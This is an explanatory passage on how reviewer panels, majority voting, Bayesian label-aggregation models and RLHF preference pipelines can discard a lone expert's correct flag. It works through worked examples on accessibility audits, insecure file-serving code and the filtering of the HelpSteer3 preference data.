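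Related experiments measured how many real problems evaluators missed and what share of their reports were mistaken. That share differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items wrongly reported as problems.

| Evaluators | Real problems missed | Reports that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 32% | 20% |
| One non-expert | 49% | 42% |
| Two experts, separate lists joined | at least 24% | 24% |
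| Two novices, separate lists joined | 22% | 46% |
| Two novices who agreed on one list | 35% | 46% |

The first two rows come from *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010) and the next two from the 2012 experiment. Joining two people's lists works like a union rule, because a problem counts if either person reported it. Under that rule, two novices found about as many real problems as two experts, but nearly half of the novices' reports were mistaken. The main advantage of expertise here was fewer false reports.

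The last row comes from *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016), in which 20 students each judged a page alone and then agreed on a joint verdict in pairs. Discussion helped a little, raising the average share of real problems found from 57 percent for a student alone to 65 percent for a pair. But in the earlier experiment, where the researchers combined the lists of two students who never spoke, pairs found 78 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students.

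In 24 cases in the same experiment, one student had found a real problem that the partner had missed, and the pair kept it 17 times (71 percent). In 47 cases, one student had reported a false problem and the partner had correctly disagreed, but the pair still kept it 29 times (62 percent). With so few cases, the gap between the two rates could easily be chance. Discussion did little to separate correct lone flags from mistaken ones, at least among novices with similar training.

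In the 2012 and 2016 experiments, the researchers treated the majority verdict of the 25 experienced evaluators as correct. If one expert noticed a barrier that the others overlooked, they counted that expert as wrong. Some of the "mistaken" reports may therefore be correct flags that were outvoted, and some of the barriers that everybody missed do not appear in the figures.

The number of evaluators a team needs also depends on the method. Brajnik and colleagues (2011), in *The Expertise Effect on Web Accessibility Evaluation Methods*, had 19 experts and 57 non-experts look for barriers that might affect particular groups, such as blind people or people with limited movement. Finding all the problems took three experts or 14 non-experts. In the WCAG experiment, by contrast, two experts together missed about a quarter. Neither result supports a fixed number for every team, but both favour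 adding an expert over adding another novice.

### What automatic checkers can detect

Checkers can measure the contrast between text and its background and find images with no text description or form fields with no label. They are much worse at judging meaning. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *The true costs of false positives in web accessibility testing* explains that if a developer describes a picture of an apple as "an orange", most checkers will pass it because a description exists. Some tools reflect this limit in their results. IBM's checker separates confirmed violations from possible ones and has a third category for matters that need human judgment.

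A checker can also miss Version 1 of the Save button. If a separate script attaches the click action, the HTML contains only a box with the word "Save", which looks like ordinary text. Even a page that met every WCAG criterion might not be usable. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the criteria covered only about half of the problems blind users encountered.

### Websites written by AI

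The most detailed recent evidence comes from Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. They had AI coding agents build 90 websites, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The plain-language requests were for a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts, and did not include accessibility requirements. Three automatic checkers examined each site at several points while a program used it, because some problems appear only after a user opens a menu or fills in a form.

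None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. On average, the checkers found problems in 80 elements per site.

| Problem | Sites affected, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Too little contrast between text and background | 90 |
| A control's name, role or state missing or wrong | 58 |
| Structure visible on screen but absent from the code | 37 |
| Visible label different from the name a screen reader uses | 36 |
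| Something that a keyboard cannot operate | 22 |
| Image or chart without a text alternative | 21 |

The keyboard figure is probably too low, because checkers can miss buttons like Version 1. Most of the keyboard failures they found in the course catalogue were areas of the page that a keyboard user could not scroll.

80 of the 90 sites received a perfect score for doing what the request asked, so a panel that tested only whether the sites worked would have found little wrong. The agents tested their work in much the same way. Nearly half of their recorded actions went into checking their own work, but none of those checks covered accessibility. The agent mentioned accessibility at some point in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning.

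Huq and colleagues then had agents rebuild 24 of the sites with a "Skill", a file of extra instructions. A general accessibility Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the score for working as requested fell by 19 points. Reviewers comparing the two versions could therefore have good reasons to prefer the less accessible one. The accessibility score is also easy to misread. It averages the share of elements with problems and the share of criteria violated, then subtracts the result from a perfect score. A site whose only fault is a Save button that can't be reached by keyboard would lose just a few points, even though keyboard users could not save anything.

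Human developers make many of the same mistakes. In *Human or LLM?* (2025), Suh, Malek and colleagues had two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, rewrite parts of ten real web projects from summaries of the original code. According to two automated checkers, the AI versions were often more accessible than the human ones, especially in contrast and image descriptions, but had trouble with ARIA. The test favoured the models, because people had already designed the pages and the models filled in one block at a time. It also counted only failures that the checkers could confirm, so it leaves out mistakes that require a person's judgment.

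### Evidence and entitlement

When a blind reviewer reports that the Save button does not work, Coyne's evidence model applies because the reviewer has tried something the others have not. Coyne's authority model also applies because the reviewer belongs to the group that cannot use the button.

These two reasons to listen should be treated differently. A sighted colleague can confirm the flag by pressing Tab, after which the team no longer depends on the blind reviewer's word. But the reviewer still has a claim to a say in what happens next, such as whether to delay the release until someone fixes the button. Laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act and the European Accessibility Act strengthen that claim, since they don't leave all of these decisions to the majority.

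Giving disabled reviewers a larger vote on everything would confuse the two reasons. Low contrast affected all 90 AI-written sites. A reviewer with no sight cannot see it, but one with low vision might notice it at once. A sighted accessibility expert may spot both problems without belonging to either group.

A common objection is that one user's experience may not represent anyone else's. Huq and colleagues asked three blind testers to carry out the same tasks on the same sites, and the testers reported ten, seven and five problems on one meal planner. Some students in the 2016 experiment also disagreed about whether a page clearly highlighted the selected control, because their browsers highlighted it differently. Both sides may have correctly described what they saw.

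The objection is strong against a general claim such as "blind people will find this page confusing", which needs several testers, but weak against "Tab skips the Save button", which anyone can reproduce in another browser. It also applies to positive results, because a beginner may be unable to save a recipe even if one experienced screen reader user manages to.

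## Why do majority votes and Bayesian models discard correct flags?

A majority vote discards a correct flag whenever most reviewers cannot see the flaw. A Bayesian model calculates the probability of a flaw from who flagged it and how reliable each reviewer is. It can do better than a vote, but only if it describes the reviewers' abilities correctly. If it gives each reviewer a single accuracy score, it can discount a lone specialist's warning even more than a vote would.

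A hypothetical panel shows both problems. Five reviewers check many functions, 2 percent of which are flawed. One reviewer is a specialist who flags 80 percent of the flawed functions. The other four are generalists who each flag 10 percent of them, a rate between the 3 and 21 percent that Braz and colleagues measured for the log and MD5 problems when reviewers had not been asked about security. Each of the five also wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound functions. Reviewers' flags are independent of one another among flawed functions, and also among sound ones.

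### What a majority catches

A majority of five needs at least three flags. For a flawed function, that can happen in two ways:

- The specialist flags it, and so do at least two generalists. The chance that at least two of four people notice something, if each notices it 10 percent of the time, is 5.23 percent. This gives 0.80 × 0.0523 = 0.0418.
- The specialist misses it, but at least three generalists flag it. This gives 0.20 × 0.0037 = 0.0007.

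The majority therefore catches about 4.3 percent of the flaws, while the specialist alone would catch 80 percent. Adding generalists makes the result worse.

| Panel | Flaws that the majority catches |
|---|---|
| The specialist alone | 80% |
| The specialist and two generalists | 15% |
| The specialist and four generalists | 4.3% |
| The specialist and eight generalists | 0.4% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne uses to defend majority labels for facts, seems to imply the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that in the original 1785 version, people choose between two answers, each person has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. The chance of a correct majority then approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five is right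 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

The generalists seem accurate enough for the theorem only when all functions are counted together. Each generalist is right about 96 percent of all functions, because nearly all of them are sound and generalists rarely object, but on flawed functions a generalist is right only 10 percent of the time. A more careful version of the theorem, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires voters to do better than chance in each possible situation, so a judge must be right more often than wrong about the guilty and also about the innocent. The generalists don't meet this requirement on flawed functions.

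Their errors are not independent overall either. If one generalist is wrong about a function, the function has a 48 percent chance of being flawed, and if it is, each of the other generalists has a 90 percent chance of being wrong too. Five reviewers who were each 96.2 percent accurate and made independent errors would reach a wrong majority verdict on about one in 2,000 functions. This panel does so on about one in 52, nearly always by approving a flawed function.

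Shared training among real reviewers makes this dependence stronger. The encyclopedia describes a dilemma that applies here. Independence is more plausible within a single kind of case, such as access-control flaws, but the narrower the kind, the more likely it is that most voters are bad at it.

### When the other voters guess

Random voters can outvote the people who know the answer. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) considers a crowd in which experts are always right and everyone else tosses a coin. It proves that in very large crowds, majority voting works if the number of experts is clearly above the square root of the crowd's size, and becomes random guessing if it is well below.

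The square root appears because random guesses rarely cancel out exactly. Among 10,000 guessers, one answer typically leads the other by roughly 100 votes, so 20 experts on the correct side often cannot change the result. In a crowd of 10,000, the majority is wrong about 42 percent of the time with 20 experts, 16 percent with 100 and 0.1 percent with 300. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, prove a version of this result for crowds of a fixed size. By their formula, about 6,400 guessers are enough to reduce the chance of a correct majority to 60 percent when there are 20 experts.

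Generalists who stay silent do more damage than those who guess, because guesses fall on both sides and partly cancel out, while every silence counts as a vote for "sound". *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) extends the jury theorem to cases where one label is rare and people may be good at recognizing only one of the labels. If specialists catch 80 percent of flaws and generalists catch 10 percent, the paper's condition requires specialists to make up more than about 57 percent of a large crowd, compared with the 20 percent they make up in the panel of five.

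### Giving accurate reviewers more weight

An obvious remedy is to give better reviewers more weight. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush derived the optimal weights for independent voters of known accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives the weight as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a voter who is right with probability *p*. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 99 percent of the time gets a weight of 4.6, one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. The 99-percent voter can therefore outvote 11 of the 60-percent voters.

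In practice, a team must estimate each person's accuracy from past answers. Someone who has been right three times out of three would get an infinite weight, which is absurd. For such cases, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious rule, with a weight of *p* − ½. They note that this rule cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. With these weights, the 99-percent expert would outvote only four of the 60-percent voters.

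For the panel, even perfect knowledge of everyone's accuracy does not help. The specialist's accuracy combines success on flawed and sound functions:

- Specialist: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 97.64 percent
- Each generalist: 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.24 percent

The weights are 3.72 for the specialist and 3.24 for each generalist. Any three reviewers still outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as an ordinary vote.

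The two accuracy scores are so close because flaws are rare. A reviewer who approved every function without reading it would score 98 percent and receive a higher weight than the specialist.

The formula for the weights also assumes that "flawed" and "sound" are equally likely before anyone votes. Berend and Kontorovich regard this as easy to correct, since a team can estimate the base rate. But correcting only this assumption makes the panel worse. Because just 2 percent of functions are flawed, the corrected formula requires at least four flags to call a function flawed, and the panel catches only 0.3 percent of the flaws. The remaining mistake is using one number for two different abilities.

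### One flag and four silences

Suppose the specialist flags a function and all four generalists stay silent. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw in three steps:

1. Start with the odds before anyone has reviewed the function. A base rate of 2 percent means odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49.
2. Multiply by a likelihood ratio for each reviewer. This is the probability of what the reviewer did if the function is flawed, divided by its probability if the function is sound.
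3. Turn the final odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

The table compares two models of the same five reviewers. One uses a single accuracy score for each reviewer, while the other uses separate sensitivity and false-alarm rates.

| Step | One accuracy score | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 |
| Specialist's flag | 0.9764 / 0.0236 = 41.4 | 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 |
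| One generalist's silence | 0.0376 / 0.9624 = 0.0391 | 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.918 |
| Four silences | 0.0391⁴ = 0.00000233 | 0.918⁴ = 0.711 |
| Final odds | 0.0204 × 41.4 × 0.00000233 = 0.00000197 | 0.0204 × 40 × 0.711 = 0.581 |
| Probability of a flaw | about 2 in a million | 0.581 / 1.581 = 37% |

The specialist's flag has almost the same effect in both columns, so the difference comes from the generalists' silence. Each generalist stays silent on 90 percent of flawed functions and 98 percent of sound ones, so silence is very weak evidence that a function is sound. If each were instead "96.24 percent accurate" on every kind of function, they would each miss only 3.76 percent of flawed functions, and four of them would almost never all miss the same flaw. Under that assumption, their silence looks like overwhelming evidence that the function is sound.

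Counting functions gives the same answer as the right-hand column. Out of 10,000 functions, 200 are flawed. The specialist is the only person to flag 105 of these and about 181 of the 9,800 sound ones. Of the 286 lone flags, 105, or 37 percent, are correct.

Shared habits would also distort the left-hand column. If the four generalists always reacted the same way, their four silences would provide only as much evidence as one. The single-score model would then give a probability of about 3 percent, more than 10,000 times its original answer. With separate rates, the same change would raise the probability only from 37 to 43 percent, because the silences were weak evidence to begin with.

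GLAD, a well-known model from 2009, makes the single-score assumption, estimating how difficult each item is but giving each reviewer only one ability score. Singer and colleagues prove that this forces the model to treat each reviewer as equally good at recognizing both labels. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) instead gives each reviewer two accuracy rates, one for each true label. Under its formula, a flag from the specialist adds about three times as much evidence as one from a generalist.

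### Why 37 percent can still lose

Many systems keep only the more probable label. A function with a 37 percent chance of being flawed is more likely sound than flawed, so such a system would store "sound" and discard the warning. It would discard all 286 lone flags, including the 105 correct ones, which account for more than half of all the flaws.

The table shows what different rules would do with 10,000 functions.

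| Rule | Flaws caught, out of 200 | Sound functions rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| More probable label, one accuracy score | 1 | 0 | 199 |
| Majority vote | 9 | 1 | 192 |
| More probable label, separate rates | 55 | 15 | 160 |
| Follow the specialist | 160 | 196 | 236 |

Choosing the more probable label with the correct rates makes the fewest mistakes, but it still misses 145 of the 200 flaws. Following the specialist makes the most mistakes but catches the most flaws. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to delay a sound function. Raykar and colleagues let the user account for this by moving the cut-off away from 50 percent. With a cut-off of 30 percent, for example, the model would accept the specialist's lone flag. But moving the cut-off would not help if a faulty model had given the flag a probability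 of 2 in a million.

Even so, the Bayesian model with separate rates is clearly better than the majority vote. If one generalist flags the same function as the specialist, the probability of a flaw rises to 76 percent, and the model classifies the function as flawed with only two votes. If three generalists flag a function and the other two reviewers don't, the probability is only 32 percent. A majority vote would reject that function but approve one that only the specialist flagged, even though the second is more likely to be flawed.

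### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The calculations so far have used the reviewers' true error rates, which a real team usually doesn't know because it doesn't know which functions are flawed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate the labels and the error rates together. They developed it for patient records, where observers can disagree and nobody knows the true answer.

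For two labels, the Dawid-Skene model works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the probability that each item is flawed, usually from the votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and use them to estimate the base rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
3. Use these rates in Bayes' rule, as in the table above, to calculate a new probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

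In step 2, an item with a 30 percent probability of a flaw counts as 0.3 of a flawed item and 0.7 of a sound one. If *q* is an item's current probability, the formulas are:

```
base rate        = average of q over all items
sensitivity      = sum of q over items the reviewer flagged
                   / sum of q over all items
false-alarm rate = sum of (1 - q) over items the reviewer flagged
                   / sum of (1 - q) over all items
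```

This back-and-forth procedure is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model. But Raykar and colleagues warn that it may settle on an answer that no small change can improve, even though a very different answer would fit the votes better. They suggest running it several times from different starting points.

### A bad start for the best reviewer

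Suppose a program takes the majority's verdict on each function as its first guess. The specialist agrees with the majority on about 96.5 percent of functions and each generalist on about 97.8 percent. The specialist is the best reviewer but scores lowest, because every correct lone flag counts as a disagreement. If the program keeps only one accuracy score per person, it gives the specialist the lowest weight in the next round, and the labels and the specialist's score then barely change.

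Separate rates avoid part of this problem, but the first estimates are still badly wrong. The next table shows what the formulas would produce from a very large number of functions. The middle column starts from the majority's verdicts. The last column starts from the share of reviewers who flagged each function, so one flag out of five counts as a 20 percent chance of a flaw. Raykar and colleagues also start this way.

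| | True value | Estimate from majority verdicts | Estimate from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.09% | 2.4% |
| Specialist's sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| Generalist's sensitivity | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Specialist's false-alarm rate | 2% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Generalist's false-alarm rate | 2% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Probability of a flaw after the specialist's lone flag | 37% | 0.14% | 12% |

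The majority's verdicts make the generalists look five times as sensitive as they are. A function gets three flags only if at least two generalists flag it, so the generalists seem to do well on the few functions that the majority calls flawed. The specialist's 105 correct lone flags per 10,000 functions count as false alarms.

Repeating the steps slowly corrects these errors. When the model starts from the majority's verdicts, its estimate of the probability that a lone flag is right rises from 0.14 percent in the first round to 2.3 percent in the fifth. With enough functions and many more rounds, it comes close to the correct 37 percent. When the model starts from vote shares, the estimate reaches 12 percent in a single round because vote shares retain the lone flags.

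A program's estimate of a reviewer's accuracy can also get stuck if it reaches exactly 0 or 100 percent. At 100 percent, the model assumes the reviewer is never wrong, so contrary evidence can't lower the estimate in later rounds. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly away from both extremes.

### When the estimates recover

The model identifies skilled reviewers mainly by their agreeing with one another more often than chance would explain, so a second specialist would help the panel greatly. In 10,000 functions, two independent specialists would both flag 128 of the 200 flaws but only about four sound functions. With one specialist, the best available support comes from the generalists. At least one of them flags the same function as the specialist for 55 flaws and 15 sound functions.

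Gao and Zhou prove that the Dawid-Skene model can identify experts even when they are too few to win a vote. In a crowd of perfect experts and reviewers who guess at random, the model's error rate falls rapidly as the crowd grows, even in cases where majority voting is no better than chance. The proof requires far more items than reviewers, and enough experts for their agreement to distinguish them from the guessers.

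*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) shows that if the first estimates of reviewers' abilities are accurate enough, one more round of estimation reduces errors about as fast as any method can as the number of reviewers grows. Having people check some of the items is one way to get such estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-checked labels to start a Dawid-Skene model that combined the answers of two language models. With a base rate of 2 percent, however, 400 functions chosen at random would contain only about eight flaws.

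Raykar and colleagues tested their method with simulated radiologists on 2,115 suspicious areas in mammograms, each of which a biopsy had shown to be cancerous or harmless. With one expert and seven novices, their method scored a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless area 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.2 percent for majority voting.

This is encouraging for a lone specialist, but the task was easier than the panel's. Cancer made up 23 percent of the cases. In a similar test with five radiologists, the novices found 55 to 60 percent of cancers, while the panel's generalists find 10 percent of flaws. The program also had 27 measurements of each area, so it could learn what cancer looked like instead of relying only on the votes.

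### When they do not recover

When flaws are rare, a model has few examples from which to estimate how well each reviewer detects them. If the panel reviews 1,000 functions, about 20 are flawed, and the majority flags only one of them. A program that starts from the majority's verdicts must estimate every reviewer's sensitivity from roughly one function. For one method of finding the initial estimates, Gao, Lu and Zhou guarantee good results if the number of items exceeds a minimum that is inversely proportional to the square of the rarest label's share. Other things being equal, lowering the base rate from 50 percent to 2 percent raises that minimum 625 times. The method may well work with fewer items, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

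The model can also err when people specialise in different subjects. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd in which half the people are 80 percent accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half have the opposite strengths. The model estimates each person's accuracy from the common items, so on the rare items it gives the most weight to people who are guessing.

If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the theorem's formula gives at least a 30 percent chance that 12 or more labels are wrong. Adding reviewers does not remove this limit unless the number of items also grows, whereas the majority's errors shrink rapidly as reviewers join. For a security team, the common items might be injection flaws and the rare ones access-control flaws. A program that learned to trust the injection experts would then ignore the reviewers who are right about access control.

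Shared blind spots are an even harder problem. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the independence of annotators' responses, given the true label, as the model's key assumption. Raykar and colleagues admit that this assumption does not really hold for radiologists, since nearly all of them recognize an advanced cancer. They also acknowledge that some radiologists are better at finding particular kinds of lesion, but their model gives each radiologist a single sensitivity for all lesions.

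Suppose the four generalists had all learned to flag any code that passes a user's file name to a serving routine, including the safe routine in Flask. They would agree on the same harmless functions and overlook the same dangerous ones. The model isn't given the true labels, so it infers whatever hidden label best explains the pattern of agreement. That label would be "breaks the generalists' rule", and the model would rate the specialist as unreliable for not following the rule. Adding more functions would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong label. Kawase and colleagues observe that most aggregation methods strengthen the majority's answers in this way, so they fail when the majority is wrong.

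### Results on rare labels

Singer and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing several methods on real crowdsourced data about subjects such as product matching, medical text and the mood of online comments. Their own model, CC-Rasch, estimates each person's ability separately for each label, along with the difficulty of each item. The table shows the average share of items with the rarest label that each method identified correctly.

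| Data | Majority vote | GLAD | Dawid-Skene | CC-Rasch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 datasets with two labels | 73% | 72% | 81% | 86% |
| Those with fewer than five votes per item | 69% | 52% | 68% | 82% |
| Three unbalanced datasets with more than two labels | 19% | 19% | 30% | 37% |

Dawid-Skene usually beat majority voting, as expected from a model that estimates each voter's error rates separately for each class. With fewer than five votes per item, it lost this advantage, and GLAD, which gives each voter a single ability score, did much worse than majority voting. These models may therefore not improve on majority voting in code review, where few changes get even five reviewers.

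Some of the differences are based on very few items. In the most unbalanced dataset, where the most common label was 19 times as frequent as the rarest, majority voting found 80 percent of the rare items and Dawid-Skene found 60 percent. Every method's score on that dataset is a multiple of 20 percent, which suggests that it had only about five rare items and that the two methods differed by one item. In the three datasets in the last row, the scores are all close to multiples of one ninth, so the rarest label probably had about nine items in each.

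On a product-matching dataset, the methods that found more of the rare items scored lower on a measure that also penalizes false reports. CC-Rasch found 83 percent of the rare items and scored 0.71, while Dawid-Skene found 64 percent and scored 0.84. PLAT, an older method that moves the cut-off between the two labels, found 89 percent and scored 0.57. *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains that PLAT's developers designed it after finding that workers are often much better at recognizing one label than the other, which harms most methods of combining their answers.

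In the 19-to-1 dataset, the rarest label made up about 5 percent of the items, more than twice the panel's base rate. The results support using separate error rates for each label but do not show that any of these methods would recover a lone specialist's flag when only 2 percent of the code is flawed.

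## What happens to a minority flag when preferences train a reward model?

A reward model usually learns from people's choices, not their flags. If a specialist rejects an answer because it exposes the server's files, the training data record which answer the specialist preferred, but not why or how much harm the other could do. That choice is then weighed against everyone else's, and the people who prepare the data may remove it before training.

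### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one answer will beat the other. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), then:

```
P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
             = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances.

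In a reward model, a neural network reads the user's request and one answer and produces the score. Training adjusts the network to make its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the recorded choices, as small as possible:

```
loss = average of -log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)
```

A comparison adds 0.11 to the total before averaging if the network gave the chosen answer a 90 percent chance, and 2.3 if it gave that answer only a 10 percent chance.

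### Hidden context

The reward model receives the request and the answers, but usually nothing about who compared them or by which criterion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but could leave poorer students unaware of how to pay for college.

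In the file-serving example, the hidden context is whether a reviewer thought about `../`. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. Suppose nine out of ten annotators prefer the insecure function by 1 unit of utility, and the tenth prefers the secure function by 20. Each votes for the function they value more.

| Measure | Calculation | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 | Secure function, by 1.1 |
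| Bradley-Terry score | ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.2 | Insecure function, by 2.2 |

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of votes, here 90 percent, which requires a reward lead of ln 9. The votes don't record how strongly each annotator prefers a function, so the lead is the same whether the tenth annotator prefers the secure function by 2 units of utility or by 2,000. Average utility, however, favours the secure function once that preference exceeds 9 units.

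Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each annotator's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The nine would then pick the insecure function only 73 percent of the time, while the tenth would almost never pick it. The insecure function's lead shrinks to about 0.65. If the tenth annotator preferred the secure function by 20 units instead of 5, the lead would barely change, because at 5 units they already pick the secure function more than 99 percent of the time.

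### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer from the same set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but a minority can sometimes win when there are more. Suppose a third function is secure but clumsy. Six generalists rank the insecure function first, the secure one second and the clumsy one last. Four specialists rank the secure function first, the clumsy one second and the insecure one last.

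| Function | Beats insecure | Beats secure | Beats clumsy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Secure | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The secure function gets the highest score, although six out of ten people prefer the insecure one, because the specialists marked the insecure function down against both alternatives. If only one reviewer in ten were a specialist, the set would need more than eight clumsy functions to produce the same result. Training sets often contain just two answers to each request, and the effect can't occur with only two.

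Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A reviewer who wanted one answer to lose could rank it below answers that are plainly worse.

Better training on the same comparisons cannot fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. The usual method does recover it if hidden context, such as what a reviewer knows, makes people's valuations vary in the same way for every answer. A security flaw breaks this condition, because knowing about `../` changes a reviewer's opinion of the insecure function much more than of the secure one.

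Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison, the worst-case ratio is at least about β/2 for every method, so with β = 10, users could end up with a fifth of the achievable average utility. For standard RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when designers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats, achieves the β/2 limit. These worst cases do not show how much utility a typical project loses.

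Recording who made each comparison would help, because a specialist's choices might then stand out as a pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, reports an earlier result that two-way comparisons cannot reveal which types of annotator are present without that record. Annotators would have to rank at least three answers instead of two.

### How a flag disappears before training

A specialist's choice may not even reach the reward model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe in detail how the chip company NVIDIA prepared 40,476 comparisons, 8,857 of them about code. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also mark both answers as invalid. The researchers then processed the votes:

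1. They removed every pair that at least one annotator had marked as invalid.
2. For each remaining pair, they kept the three votes that agreed most.
3. They removed the pair if those three votes still differed by more than 2 points.
4. They averaged the three votes and rounded to a whole number. If the result was 0, they published the pair but did not use it to train reward models.

The table applies these rules to invented votes on the file-serving functions. Negative numbers indicate a preference for the insecure Function A, and the last vote in each row is the specialist's.

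| Votes | Result | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −1, +3 | The three votes of −2 remain | Learns that A is better |
| −2, −1, +3 | The votes differ too much | Never sees the pair |
| −1, −1, +1 | The average rounds to 0 | Never sees the pair |
| −2, −2, −2, −1, invalid | One person marked the pair invalid | Never sees the pair |

A lone specialist can sometimes get a comparison removed but can never make the reward model learn that B is better. The last row would be most likely if both functions were insecure. The specialist could then keep the model from learning to prefer either one, but not teach it that both are dangerous.

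Wang and colleagues explain that large disagreement suggests the task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something important. If annotators overlooked something, removing the pair also removes the evidence of what they missed. The researchers' description of this step does not include the number of pairs they removed for disagreement.

The instructions also made a flag less likely to affect the vote. Annotators rated correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, but not security. Overall helpfulness could include any other relevant quality, so a specialist could count security there. For code, the instructions mentioned readable comments and coding style. If two answers seemed tied, annotators were told to slightly prefer the shorter one. Someone who saw no difference in safety between the two file-serving functions would therefore have had a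 reason in the instructions to choose A.

Annotators also wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice, where a specialist could have mentioned `../`. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for common words about qualities such as correctness and length, but none of the words concerned security. The Bradley-Terry reward models learned only from the numerical preferences. A second type of reward model wrote its own critique before giving a score, but its training rewarded it for matching the annotators' numbers and did not use their explanations.

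Other projects lose flags at different points. OpenAI's InstructGPT project screened annotators by how well they agreed with the researchers. Coyne reports that Anthropic did not do this in a 2022 project, although it banned a few people whose work was very poor. Coyne also finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a single label does not have to cover both criteria. It describes the 12,000 harmlessness questions without specifying whether any involved insecure code.

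There is a good argument for filtering out disputed pairs, because most disagreement has nothing to do with hidden flaws. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on the individual votes behind two datasets, including votes that an earlier NVIDIA release left out because annotators disagreed too much. Annotators had conflicting preferences on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. But in a sample of disputed pairs, errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. The researchers note that annotators can find errors hard to detect or disagree about how much they matter. A filter based only on the size of a disagreement removes these cases along with the disputes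 about style.

### Estimating a spread of scores

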